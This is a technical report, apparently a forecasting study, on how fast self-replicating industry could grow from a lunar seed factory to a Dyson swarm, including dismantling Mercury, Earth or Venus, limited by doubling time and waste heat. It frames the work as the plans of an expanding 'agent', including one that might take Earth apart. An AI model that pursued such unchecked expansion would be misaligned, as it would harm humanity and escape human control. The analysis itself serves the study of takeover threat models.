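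The team estimates that robots would have to dig 2,984 tonnes of soil for each tonne of such a factory, and its tables show that the ratio is this high because of iodine. Each 100-tonne copy would contain about half a kilogram of iodine, and extracting that much would take nearly 300,000 tonnes of soil.

NASA solved this by designing out the rare elements. Its factory uses 18 elements instead of 84, which lowers R to 45. The wiring, for example, is aluminium wrapped in basalt thread. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, the study's chemistry appendix, estimates that a factory able to produce all 84 would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. Even with 18 elements, most of the digging is for the last tenth of the material, since every composition the team tested passed 90 per cent closure with an R between 2 and 14. The scarcity of some elements also rules out simply moving Binder's fast-doubling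 solar grid to the Moon, because his panels are plastic film containing iodine and lunar soil has only about 100 parts per million of carbon.

Another obstacle is that the machines for making difficult parts have parts of their own. If the parts on the list require an average of 0.9 new ones each, the list grows to ten times its original length. If every part requires one or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Gilbreath report no logical barrier to full closure, but say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy can be.

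### Freitas's probe

Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, had already designed a larger replicator. It would fly to another star and land a 443-tonne seed on a small moon of a Jupiter-like planet. Over 500 years, the seed would grow into a 346,000-tonne factory, which would spend another 500 years building one new probe of 10.7 million tonnes, 94 per cent of it fusion fuel. Without the growth stage, the seed would need 390,000 years to build the probe.

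Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 500 years per copy is misleading as a growth rate. The seed multiplies its mass 780 times in the first 500 years, so it doubles every 52 years. At that pace it would match Mercury's mass in about 3,100 years, not the 30,000 that a 500-year doubling time implies. Freitas chose the 500 years and sized the equipment to fit, including about 21 balloon-borne plants that extract fuel from the planet's atmosphere. More balloons would gather fuel faster, so slow fuel-gathering does not set the schedule, although Armstrong and Sandberg suggest it does.

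The design also shows why electronics are difficult to include. Freitas assumed that a machine for ordinary heavy parts produces its own weight in about a week, while a chip-making machine takes 32 years. Making the factory's computers on schedule would have required 709 tonnes of chip-making machines, more than the weight of the entire seed, so he planned for a group of ordinary machines to copy themselves for 267 years before turning into chip-makers.

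Better computers have removed much of that problem. Freitas allowed nine tonnes for each copy of the probe's instructions. Each copy is about a terabyte of data, which now fits on a memory card. But modern chips are much harder to make. They are also light, so it makes sense to keep shipping them from Earth for as long as possible.

Living things copy themselves far faster than either design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that biology might not be the limit, because engineers can make a large short-term sacrifice to build infrastructure that allows faster copying later, and evolution cannot. But most animals are a poor comparison in terms of closure. As Freitas pointed out, people can reproduce only with a "stockroom" of air, water and food, including vitamins. Lichen is closer to a lunar factory because it can live on bare rock, but it grows very slowly.

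### Designs that import the difficult parts

Several designs rely at first on Earth for the parts the factory can't make itself. A plan in the *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) has a lunar installation copy itself every 90 days, using about four tonnes of specialised parts from Earth each time. After seven doublings there would be 128 installations, sending 300,000 tonnes of lunar material into space a year. The imports would also double each time, reaching about 256 tonnes in 90 days for the seventh doubling, so this approach works for a few years but not indefinitely.

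*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes that people on Earth operate the first machines by remote control, and that each generation of machines make more of its own parts until the industry runs itself and needs nothing from Earth. The plan would land as little as 12 tonnes over about 20 years and end with between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of equipment. This is probably the better strategy for a small seed, because the seed could leave out the machinery for rare elements until the factory was large.

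The factory proposed in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) is not fully autonomous either. People would run it from Earth if it were on the Moon and on site if it were farther away, and Earth would supply the most complicated machines. Shubov calculates that about 50 doublings would produce 10¹⁹ tonnes of structures and machinery, with electric power equal to a little under 1 per cent of the Sun's output. That implies a starting mass of about 9,000 tonnes. The human team has to grow with the factory and would become impractically large long before the fiftieth doubling. An AI would not have this problem if it could run more copies of itself on computers the factory made.

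A more recent design, in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), uses 20-tonne factory modules with two megawatts of nuclear power each. That is six times as much power per tonne as NASA's seed, and the reactors keep running through the lunar night. The design mostly uses simple parts made from common minerals, and gets the materials it still lacks from asteroids.

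### Replication time matters more than seed mass

These designs differ in seed mass and speed. The table shows how many years each combination would take to reach Mercury's mass, excluding setup time and assuming full closure and a constant doubling time.

| Seed mass | Doublings needed | Doubling every month | Every year | Every 2 years (NASA) | Every 52 years (Freitas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
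| 12 tonnes | 64.6 | 5.4 | 65 | 129 | 3,400 |
| 100 tonnes | 61.5 | 5.1 | 62 | 123 | 3,200 |
| 10,000 tonnes | 54.9 | 4.6 | 55 | 110 | 2,900 |
| 1 million tonnes | 48.2 | 4.0 | 48 | 96 | 2,500 |

Halving the doubling time of NASA's seed would cut its 123 years by 61.5, while doubling its mass would cut them by only two. To save 61.5 years through mass alone, the seed would have to weigh 180 billion tonnes, about 45 times the NASA team's estimate of the world's annual industrial output. The 30-gram replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg assume for interstellar probes would need only 22 more doublings than NASA's seed.

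The seed's mass matters mainly when it affects the doubling time. A seed too light to carry a chip plant or a good refinery may copy itself slowly or depend on imports.

Slow replicators also have trouble with wear. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) models an industry that produces new plant at a rate u, reinvests a share β of it and retires old plant at a rate δ. Its growth rate is then

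g = βu − δ.

If machines last 30 years, about 3 per cent of them wear out each year, and a factory that needs more than 30 years to make its own mass will shrink. Freitas's seed grows by 1.3 per cent a year. It avoids shrinking in his design because he allows less than 0.1 per cent a year for spare parts, although he also writes that industrial factories generally have a maximum working life of 30 years.

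The Moon's surface has room for about three billion of NASA's factories, which the industry would reach after 31 or 32 doublings, or some 63 years. Together they would have only four billionths of the Moon's mass, and the industry would be about halfway through the doublings it needs to match Mercury's mass. To keep doubling, it would have to build upward, dig down, or move into space, where it could spread out and collect more sunlight.

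### Getting a seed off Earth

A 100-tonne seed is small for the rockets now in development. According to Struhsaker's newsletter article *Orbital Data Centers*, SpaceX's Starship can lift 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit, six times as much as the company's Falcon 9. Landing on the Moon from there requires a further change in speed of about 6 km/s. With methane-fuelled engines, each tonne landed, including the ship itself, requires roughly five tonnes in low orbit. If the ship weighs as much as its cargo, delivering one seed takes about 1,000 tonnes in orbit, or ten Starship flights. Falcon 9, which already flies more than a hundred times a year, would need 60.

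Plans to put AI data centres in orbit indicate how much launch capacity there might be. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), which examines the economics of these plans, puts the current launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram. At that price, launching 1,000 tonnes costs $1.5 billion. At $50 per kilogram, which might be possible if Starship becomes as reliably reusable as Falcon, it costs $50 million. In May 2026, Forethought estimated that Starship could reach the necessary cost and flight rate within three to five years if development stayed roughly on track.

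BCG (2026), a consultancy, estimates that launching one gigawatt of computing would cost about $30 billion at the current launch price, which implies a mass of 20,000 tonnes. The same launch capacity could deliver 20 of NASA's seeds to the Moon. So anyone able to launch a large orbital data centre could also launch a lunar seed, if they had one.

Some of the engineering overlaps too. Forethought expects lightweight radiators to shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, against 13 for those on the International Space Station. At those rates, shedding 1.7 megawatts would take five to ten tonnes of radiators, which NASA's mass table does not list. Repairs are a bigger problem. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent of chips fail each year and that nobody replaces them in orbit, so operators would have to launch about 40 per cent more supporting hardware. A lunar factory without its own chip plant would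 have to import chips both to replace failed ones and to equip new machines.

An agent that wants a planet's mass of industry would lose little by waiting some months for a rocket. Shortening the doubling time by one month would save five years over the 61.5 doublings in the NASA example. The agent could also launch early and send better designs by radio while the factory grew.

### What exists and what is still on paper

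Shubov wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet built a self-replicating factory. Freitas cites simple machines from the 1950s that copied themselves, but only in specially prepared surroundings. Robots have long helped to make robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where about 100 people would supervise robots building other robots. Such a plant has low closure, because other industries supply its materials and components.

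Engineers have demonstrated some of the steps separately. By 1981, laboratory tests had shown that an electric field could sort the minerals in simulated lunar soil. Printers have made plastic and metal parts in space, and 12 Chinese satellites have run an AI model in orbit. But nobody has combined mining, refining, chip-making and assembly into a system that copies itself.

Opinions differ on how far off that is. *Self replicating probes in SETI* calls self-replication technology "under development and imminent". *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* more cautiously finds it credible that engineers could combine existing robotic assembly and printing into a system for making a limited range of products over the next few decades. It regards an unattended industrial network as a further step. The cautious view fits the record better, given how little anyone has built since 1980, but it is a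 forecast about engineering at a human pace.

Shubov thinks that designing the machinery for shaping and assembling parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. A million expert-level AI systems could supply that labour within a year. Testing would take longer, because a factory that takes two years to copy itself needs at least two years for a full trial.

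## Taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm

An industry that covered the whole Moon would still catch only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. To grow much further, it would need collectors in open space, and the best-known plan is to build them with material from Mercury. Mercury is the smallest planet, so lifting rock off it takes relatively little energy. It has almost no atmosphere to slow a launch, and sunlight there is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth.

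The plan appears in the 2013 preprint of *Eternity in six hours*. Armstrong and Sandberg drew on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, who had imagined Dyson swarms that work as giant computers. The journal version cuts the calculation to one paragraph, so readers will need the preprint to find the assumptions.

### The five assumptions

The swarm would orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, where a complete sphere would have an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Large, light mirrors would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells to generate power, some of which would be beamed to Mercury. If half of Mercury's mass became mirrors, each square metre could weigh 3.92 kg, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this ample. They expect the real structure to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by stiffer struts.

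Their timetable rests on five assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable energy, after all the losses in concentrating, converting and beaming it.
2. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. A tenth of the energy throws material off the planet, at 9 megajoules per kilogram, and the rest goes to processing and losses.
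4. It takes five years to turn material into collectors and put them in the right orbits.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The five years allow ample time for orbital travel, since Mercury goes round the Sun about 20 times in that period. The assumption about usable material is harder to judge. Mercury is roughly 70 per cent metal, most of it iron, but nearly all the iron is in the core. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* puts the crust at only 1 per cent iron, with 7 per cent aluminium and 10 per cent magnesium. The first collectors would therefore need other metals, as Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge. Later ones would need a way to mine the hot core, though Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that its heat might help to power the project.

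They also treat the five numbers as averages over the whole job. Finding a free orbit is trivial at first but becomes difficult by the trillionth collector. Toward the end, Mercury has little gravity left to overcome, so chemistry takes more energy than lifting does.

### Why the five-year wait sets the pace

The first square kilometre of panels receives about 9.1 gigawatts of sunlight and supplies 3 gigawatts of usable power. A tenth of that power lifts roughly 34 kg of material off Mercury each second. Over five years this adds up to 5.3 million tonnes, half of which is usable and makes nearly 700 square kilometres of collector. The first of these collectors starts working at the beginning of the sixth year and the last at the end of the tenth.

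Taking Mercury apart would take decades because of the delay between launching material and getting power from the collectors made from it, not because of a shortage of energy. One square kilometre of panels collects enough energy in less than three days to lift the rock for another square kilometre. If collectors could start working as soon as their material left the ground, the swarm would double every two days and the job would take under four months.

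A short equation captures the effect. Let A be the working area, τ the five-year wait, and k the area of new collector that each unit of working area can launch per year. Then

dA/dt = k A(t − τ).

The area grows in steps at first, because each batch of collectors has to wait for the one before. The steps gradually blur into smooth exponential growth at a rate λ, where

λ = k e^(−λτ).

With Armstrong and Sandberg's numbers, k is about 135 per year if the launchers lift waste rock along with the useful material, and 270 if they leave the waste behind. The doubling time is about eight months in both cases. People discussing the plan sometimes make the large error of taking the five years to be the doubling time. The swarm needs 55 doublings to grow from one square kilometre to a full sphere, which would take 276 years at five years each.

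Armstrong and Sandberg report that taking Mercury apart takes 31 years and 85 days, and that the planet loses most of its mass in the last four years. Solving the equation gives 31.5 years if only usable rock is launched and nearly 36 if all of the planet is, so their result fits the first case better. Half of the launching happens in the final eight months.

Most of the other assumptions have little effect on the 31-year total. Night on Mercury lasts about 88 Earth days, and the starting array's panels, lying flat on the ground, would average only a third of their noon power. Starting with a third of the power delays the finish by just one year. Putting all of the energy into lifting, ten times the assumed share, cuts the 31 years to about 22. Reducing the wait from five years to one has a larger effect, cutting the 31 years to less than nine.

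### Faster growth, thinner collectors and a swarm at Mars

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that advanced automated industry could double every month, the pace assumed in the four-year schedule for a million-tonne seed. If machines took five months instead of five years to turn rock into a working collector, the swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's model would also double monthly, and the last material would leave Mercury after 4.4 years. The 31-year and four-year estimates therefore differ in how quickly they assume machines can do this. Kokotajlo noted that his estimate leaves out heat.

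An agent could also avoid much of the early wait by building on Mercury's surface. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* examines how far the project could get without launching anything. The swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's model takes almost 17 years to catch as much sunlight as panels covering Mercury would, while a surface industry that doubled monthly would reach that level in about two years.

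Thinner collectors save more. An iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs 7.9 grams per square metre, so a complete sphere would take 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg of iron, a thousandth of Mercury's mass, not counting struts and engines. Each tonne launched now makes 500 times as much collector, and the launching takes about 15 years instead of 31, even with the five-year wait. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* points to a further saving, which is to place the collectors as close to the star as possible when there isn't enough material to catch most of its light. The same area catches more light there.

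Jack Smith's plan in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* looks slower, at about fifty years, and aims to collect far less power. Smith chose Mars because it is easier to reach than Mercury and its environment is less damaging to electronics. Some 5.5 billion mirror satellites of about 290 kg each would circle Mars and reflect light to stations on the planet's surface, which would send power to Earth. The goal is to supply 18.5 terawatts, humanity's power consumption in 2019. The mirrors would catch less than two trillionths of the Sun's output, and only 0.74 to 2.77 per cent of the light they caught would reach Earth as power.

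The launch rate determines how long Smith's swarm takes to build. Each launcher is an electromagnetic track that fires one satellite every five seconds, so a single track would need 870 years to launch them all. Smith's plan adds one track a year and puts 90 per cent of the power back into construction, which cuts the time to 47 years, plus about four to set up the first base. If the number of tracks doubled every year instead, the launches would take a little over nine years. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, but Smith uses 1.88, which is the length of the Martian year in Earth years. At the correct distance, sunlight is 1.5 times as strong, so the swarm would need a third fewer satellites.

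### More heat than Mercury can shed

None of these timetables accounts for heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers the case where a finished swarm sends the Sun's full output to Mercury and all of it turns to heat. Mercury's surface of 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres would have to be at about 97,000 K to radiate 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, collectors start work five years after launch, so only about 0.4 per cent of the swarm is running when the last rock leaves Mercury, delivering about 5 × 10²³ watts. If nine-tenths of this power became heat on the ground, Mercury's original surface would reach about 18,000 K, three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. The ground would pass 1,000 K around the twenty-first year, when the project has removed only a hundred-thousandth of Mercury's usable material.

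Some readers also objected that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics, since no arrangement of mirrors can make a target hotter than the source of the light. The rule is correct, and it would limit mirrors to delivering about 5 × 10²¹ watts to Mercury, a hundredth of what the schedule needs at its peak. Sandberg replied that the collectors would first convert the sunlight to electricity or microwaves and shed their waste heat in space. A beam made that way can heat a target beyond the Sun's temperature, as lasers do. This answers the objection, but the plan still needs a way to keep its machines from melting.

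The limit is easy to derive. Suppose a fraction η of the energy used on the planet ends up as lifting energy and the rest becomes heat there. Each joule of lifting then produces

h = (1 − η) / η

joules of waste heat. Removing the whole planet takes its binding energy U, so the total heat is hU. A surface of radius R at temperature T can radiate 4πR²σT⁴ watts. Dividing one by the other gives the heat-limited time:

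t = hU / (4πR²σT⁴).

For Mercury, with U = 1.79 × 10³⁰ joules, the formula gives these times:

| Surface temperature | 10% of energy lifts rock | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 120,000 years | 13,400 years | 1,490 years | 135 years |
| 2,000 K | 7,500 years | 840 years | 93 years | 8.4 years |
| 3,000 K | 1,490 years | 165 years | 18 years | 1.7 years |
| 4,000 K | 470 years | 52 years | 5.8 years | 6 months |

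These times are somewhat too short because the surface shrinks as the planet does. The energy needed to lift a layer is proportional to the fourth power of the remaining radius, and the area that sheds the heat is proportional to the square. Accounting for this layer by layer multiplies every entry by 5/3. For planets of the same density, the time grows as the cube of the radius.

Machines could hardly work in the conditions described in the lower rows of the table. Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K. Tantalum hafnium carbide, which has about the highest melting point of any material, melts near 4,000 K. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers tungsten barges floating on lava, with refrigerators to protect the machinery, but the hot side of each refrigerator would melt.

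High efficiency is also hard to reach. The 10 per cent column follows Armstrong and Sandberg's split of the energy. It is too pessimistic if the smelting happens in orbit, where they imagine a factory, because the ground would then have to absorb only the losses from digging, launching and receiving power. But Smith's figures for the efficiency of turning a microwave beam back into electricity are 85 to 92 per cent, so receivers alone would waste about a tenth of the power. Launchers with superconducting magnets can in theory approach perfect efficiency, but the magnets have to stay extremely cold, which is hard to manage on ground at 1,000 K. The 90 per cent column is a reasonable guess for a good design. At 1,000 K, with the correction for shrinking, it gives about 2,500 years.

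### Ways around the limit

Sandberg agrees that waste heat is not a trivial problem and that it could slow mining concentrated in one place. Since 2013 he has come to prefer collectors made of very light foil that sunlight helps to hold up. He says the largest asteroids would supply enough material for these, so Mercury would not have to be taken apart. He worries more about scheduling than heat, that is, how many machines of each kind to build at each stage.

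The calculations support his claim about foil. Light pressure can balance the Sun's gravity on an absorbing sheet that weighs about 0.8 grams per square metre. A full sphere of such sheets at Mercury's distance from the Sun would weigh 3.2 × 10¹⁹ kg. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* gives the mass of the asteroid belt as 2.39 × 10²¹ kg, so the sphere would need a little over one per cent of that mass.

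Thin collectors help even if the material comes from Mercury. Removing a small fraction α of a planet takes about (5/3)α of its binding energy. If half the launched material is waste, the thousandth-of-a-millimetre film needs 0.2 per cent of Mercury, which takes 0.33 per cent of the binding energy to remove. With 90 per cent efficiency and ground at 1,000 K, the time limit set by radiating waste heat falls from about 1,500 years for the whole planet to five. Launcher efficiency still matters, because at 10 per cent the limit is 400 years even with thin film.

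An expanding optimizer that wants the Sun's power can capture nearly all of it using about 0.2 per cent of Mercury, and heat delays it by years at most if its launchers are good. If it wants the planet's matter, it has to remove the other 99.8 per cent too, and making the collectors thinner does not speed that up.

Asteroids ease the heat problem in another way, because they are small and scattered and each can radiate separately. Smelting a kilogram of rock produces as much heat there as anywhere else, but lifting material off an asteroid takes hardly any energy, so a builder can easily move the rock to wherever there is room for radiators. But sunlight in the belt is roughly fifty times weaker than at Mercury, and all the asteroids together have less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass. They could supply enough material for a thin swarm, but not for the heavy one in the 2013 plan.

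For Mercury itself, the obvious remedy is more radiating surface. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) notes that energy can be collected, used and radiated as heat in different places. Keeping to the 31-year schedule at 1,000 K would require radiators with about 110,000 times Mercury's surface area. Even at a kilogram per square metre, they would use less than a ten-thousandth of the planet's mass. The hard part is getting the heat to them, because a structure tall enough to reach them would collapse under its own weight. One suggestion is to support heat exchangers on orbital rings, bands of fast-moving material that circle a planet and hold up platforms above it. Nobody has worked out how much power these rings would need.

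Mercury could not store this much heat. Warming the whole planet by 1,000 K would absorb about 1.6 × 10²⁹ joules, a hundredth of the waste heat at 10 per cent efficiency. Rock also conducts heat so slowly that the heat would travel only about 25 metres down in ten years.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* has a more promising idea, in which an orbiting cup does most of the lifting. A machine on the ground throws rock a few hundred metres up, and the heavy metal cup, on a fast orbit, closes around the rock and carries it away. About half of the energy becomes heat, but most of that heat ends up in the cup, which can cool in space. The post leaves open how large a cup would have to be to survive the impact and how soon it could make another pass. Those are serious gaps, because the cup meets the rock at more than 4 km/s.

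The remaining proposals allow the surface to melt. Antimatter charges could blast rock into space without leaving machinery behind to melt, and the ground would cool quickly between blasts because hot surfaces radiate so much heat. Alternatively, the agent could boil the planet. At 97,000 K the average iron atom moves at 6 km/s, well above Mercury's escape speed of 4.3 km/s, and 1/256 of the Sun's output would be enough to bring the average silicon atom to escape speed. The agent would then have to catch a cloud of metal vapour spreading around the Sun. Boiling the planet and spinning it apart with light both require a large existing swarm, so neither method helps to build the first swarm.

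### A swarm that nobody maintains

A finished swarm would need constant attention. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) examines whether a swarm could outlast its builders and remain visible to astronomers for millions of years, and finds that most swarms would quickly destroy themselves once their guidance failed.

The danger comes from speed. Lacki assumes collectors slightly tougher than today's satellites, which break apart at impact speeds of a few hundred metres per second. Objects circling the Sun at Earth's distance move at 30 km/s, and if their orbits point in different directions they meet at similar speeds. The average time before a given collector is hit is roughly

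t ≈ orbital period / (2π × fraction of the sky covered).

In a complete swarm at Earth's distance with randomly arranged orbits, a collector would go about two months on average before a collision. The swarm would be destroyed much sooner, because some of its many collectors would collide almost at once and the debris would spread the damage. The first fragments are too small to shatter an intact collector, but they make craters in it, and some of the pieces thrown out are large enough to shatter other collectors. In Lacki's simulations, this cascade destroys most of the collectors in a little over two days. Both times are shorter at Mercury's distance, because orbits there are shorter and faster. The same formulas give an average of 14 days before a collision and about six hours for the cascade.

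Builders would plan the collectors' orbits rather than choose them at random, and Armstrong and Sandberg rely on existing orbit designs and small course corrections. But any two circular orbits of the same size around the Sun cross at two points, so rings of collectors that never cross need slightly different distances from the Sun, and a swarm that covers the whole sky needs many rings. Lacki's safest layout tilts each ring a little more than its neighbour, so that collectors in adjacent rings move in nearly the same direction. If builders add more rings than can fit without crossing, collectors have to pass through gaps between other collectors, which they can do only while their guidance works.

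The planets' gravity gradually disorders even a well-arranged swarm. At Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter disturbs orbits over about 150,000 years. The formula behind that estimate gives about 600,000 years at Mercury's distance, where Venus is about as disruptive as Jupiter. Rings tilted more than 39 degrees from the disturbing planet's orbit are affected most, because the Lidov–Kozai effect stretches their circular orbits into long ellipses that cut through the rest of the swarm.

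The cascade ends in dust, and around a star as bright as the Sun, light pressure blows the finest grains out of the system within about one orbit. Readers of *Megastructures* (2025), a Centauri Dreams article about Lacki's paper, asked whether the debris might form new planets instead. Lacki thinks something like that could happen around dim stars, whose light is too weak to clear the debris. Some of the grains lost from other stars' swarms might reach our solar system. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) calculates that a search of one cubic metre of lunar soil could test whether nearly every star once had a swarm with the mass of a planet.

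An agent that stayed to look after its swarm could easily avoid all this. Collectors can steer by tilting in the sunlight, and one as heavy as Armstrong and Sandberg's, at Mercury's distance, could change its speed by up to a quarter of a kilometre per second each year. Correcting a noticeable drift takes a change of about half a kilometre per second, and the planets need many thousands of years to cause that much drift. Lacki also raises the more drastic option of removing the planets that disturb the swarm. Throwing Jupiter out of the system would take decades of the Sun's full output. Steering is so easy for an actively controlled swarm that Earth's pull gives the agent hardly any reason to remove the planet.

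## Taking Earth or Venus apart

Earth's matter is a better reason for an agent to take it apart than its gravity, since Earth and Venus hold about nine-tenths of the rock and metal in the inner solar system. Even an agent that only wanted Earth out of the way might dismantle it because, as Lacki points out, a rocky planet takes less energy to pull apart than to throw out of its system. Pulling Earth apart would take a week of the Sun's output, while ejecting it would take about 80 days' worth.

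### Eight centuries of sunlight for Jupiter

The proposal to use planets as building material is as old as the Dyson swarm. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson urged astronomers to look for stars that aliens had surrounded with matter. To show that a civilisation could obtain enough material, he used Jupiter as his example. Taking it apart and rearranging it would need about 10³⁷ joules, or 800 years of the Sun's output. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would come to two tonnes per square metre, forming a layer two or three metres thick with room for people and machinery.

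Dyson did not break down his energy figure, but it is generous. The uniform-density formula gives Jupiter a binding energy of 2.1 × 10³⁶ joules, or about 170 years of the Sun's total output, so his figure leaves plenty of energy for transport and losses. Collecting all the energy he allowed would also take much less time than the roughly 3,000 years he gave for industry to grow a trillionfold at one per cent a year.

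Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, objects that the builders would not start with the Sun's whole output. The sunlight that strikes Jupiter would take about 400 billion years to supply 10³⁷ joules. Carrigan therefore expects construction to take much longer than a thousand years. Building a swarm from smaller bodies first could probably solve this problem in decades.

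A second objection is that the planets contain too little usable material. *Making Habitable Worlds* (Narasimha, Safonova and Sivaram, 2023) estimates that builders could use only about 13 per cent of Jupiter, because the rest is hydrogen and helium. The inner planets would add only enough for a layer 1.5 cm thick over a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun. This is a serious problem for Dyson's inhabited layer but not for a swarm of thin collectors. The hydrogen could also serve as fuel, since the paper notes that fusing it would release as much energy as the Sun emits in roughly 100 million years.

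### Spinning a planet until its equator flies off

Dyson described a way to take planets apart in a 1966 essay, "The Search for Extraterrestrial Technology". Voros (2014), in *Galactic-scale macro-engineering*, lists the rules Dyson set himself: think of the biggest projects that physics allows, use only technology that people in 1965 could understand, and ignore the cost. Dyson was therefore showing that a planet can be taken apart, and he had no reason to look for the fastest method.

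In *Xenology*, Freitas (1979) describes wrapping the planet in conducting cables along its lines of latitude. Current in the cables turns the planet into a giant electromagnet. A stream of electrical generators orbits through the magnetic field and produces an opposing field, which makes the planet spin faster as the generators lose orbital momentum. In a 1998 Web of Stories interview, *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson compared the arrangement to a homopolar generator, in which a conductor turning in a magnetic field produces a current. Such a generator works as a motor when run in reverse. Dyson said he got the idea from the novelist Olaf Stapledon and was not advocating it.

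The planet starts to come apart when its equator moves so fast that gravity can no longer hold it down. For a rigid sphere of density ρ, this happens when one rotation takes

P = √(3π / Gρ).

The radius cancels out, so planets of the same density break up at the same rotation period, whatever their size. The formula gives 84 minutes for Earth, 85 for Mercury, 87 for Venus and just under three hours for Jupiter. Dyson, as quoted by Freitas, gives about 100 minutes for a planet of Earth's size, the period at which "the equator is just ready to take off into space". His longer period is reasonable because a real planet bulges at the equator as it speeds up, which weakens gravity there.

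Freitas estimates that spinning Earth up to this speed would take 4 × 10³⁰ joules, which is about ten times too low. Given Earth's moment of inertia (its resistance to being spun faster), reaching one rotation every 100 minutes takes 4.4 × 10³¹ joules, or 32 hours of the Sun's total output. That is a fifth of Earth's binding energy, and the builders have to supply most of the rest afterwards. Material leaving the equator has only enough speed to orbit, so it forms a disc around the planet. Further torque adds material to the disc, and the builders must then lift it out.

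Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever Happened to Dyson Spheres* gives tens of thousands of years for a planet like Jupiter to reach breakup. A rough calculation for Earth shows that such a scheme is slow because the push is weak. Reaching breakup in 20,000 years takes an average sideways push of about 50 pascals over the whole surface, equal to the pressure under five millimetres of water. A magnetic field of about 8 millitesla, roughly that of a fridge magnet, could provide it. Reaching breakup in 20 years would take a field of about a quarter of a tesla, which is weaker than the field in a hospital MRI scanner.

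Momentum is much harder to supply. If each kilogram of generator lost 10 km/s of speed while passing at two Earth radii from the centre, the 20,000-year schedule would need a billion tonnes of generators to pass every second, and the 20-year schedule would need a trillion. The generators could be reused, but something would have to restore their speed after each pass. Freitas also reports a current density of only microamperes per square centimetre. That figure is doubtful, because the conductors would then have to be hundreds of kilometres thick to produce even the weaker field.

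### Spinning a planet with light

Sunlight can also supply momentum, because light pushes on whatever it hits. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers spinning Mercury apart by aiming the Sun's entire output at one edge of the planet. The force would be the solar luminosity divided by the speed of light, or 1.3 × 10¹⁸ newtons. The post estimates that the equator would reach escape speed in 11 years, but its own formula gives about 14, with the planet breaking up after about ten. Breaking up Venus the same way would take about 350 years, and Earth about 470.

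According to the post, the spinning planet would stretch and split into two bodies circling each other, whereas Dyson expected a disc. Either would help the builders, but the planet would probably boil first. Light carries very little momentum for its energy, so when Mercury's equator is moving at 3 km/s, only about a hundred-thousandth of the beam's energy goes into turning the planet. The surface would have to reflect almost all of the rest, because absorbing more than a hundred-millionth of it would heat the surface above 1,000 K. The builders would also need lasers, because mirrors cannot concentrate that much sunlight on such a small target.

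Light is also a wasteful way to move planets. Narasimha and colleagues propose using lasers to move planets into more habitable orbits, and calculate that shifting a planet like Mars by 0.3 times the Earth–Sun distance over a few thousand years would take about 10³² joules, 20 times the energy needed to take Mars apart. Dyson's generators are a better source of torque because they push with slow, heavy matter.

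### Why Earth takes eighteen times as long as Mercury

If the builders launch rock from the surface instead, waste heat limits them as it does on Mercury, and the limit is much tighter on a larger planet. Each square metre of surface has more rock beneath it, in proportion to density times radius. Each kilogram is also harder to lift, in proportion to density times radius squared. Multiplying the two gives a heat-limited time proportional to

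ρ²R³.

Earth takes 18.4 times as long to take apart as Mercury. Its radius is 2.61 times Mercury's, which alone makes the time 17.8 times as long, and its slightly higher density accounts for the rest. Venus takes 14 times as long as Mercury.

The times below are this report's own calculations, not published estimates. They use binding energies of 2.24 × 10³² joules for Earth and 1.57 × 10³² joules for Venus, which treat each planet as uniformly dense, and assume that each planet's full original surface radiates perfectly into space. Each column heading gives the share of the energy used on the planet that goes into lifting rock.

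| Planet and surface temperature | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 1,000 K | 2.2 million years | 246,000 years | 27,300 years | 2,480 years |
| Earth, 2,000 K | 138,000 years | 15,400 years | 1,710 years | 155 years |
| Earth, 3,000 K | 27,300 years | 3,030 years | 340 years | 31 years |
| Venus, 1,000 K | 1.7 million years | 190,000 years | 21,100 years | 1,920 years |
| Venus, 2,000 K | 107,000 years | 11,900 years | 1,320 years | 120 years |
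| Venus, 3,000 K | 21,100 years | 2,350 years | 260 years | 24 years |

As on Mercury, the shrinking surface makes dismantling take five-thirds as long. At 1,000 K and 90 per cent efficiency, dismantling Earth would take about 45,000 years, compared with a week if binding energy were the only limit. To finish in a week at that temperature, the machinery would have to turn less than a ten-millionth of its energy into heat on the ground. Dyson's estimate of 800 years for Jupiter is too short for the same reason, since Jupiter would take about two million years at 1,000 K and 90 per cent efficiency.

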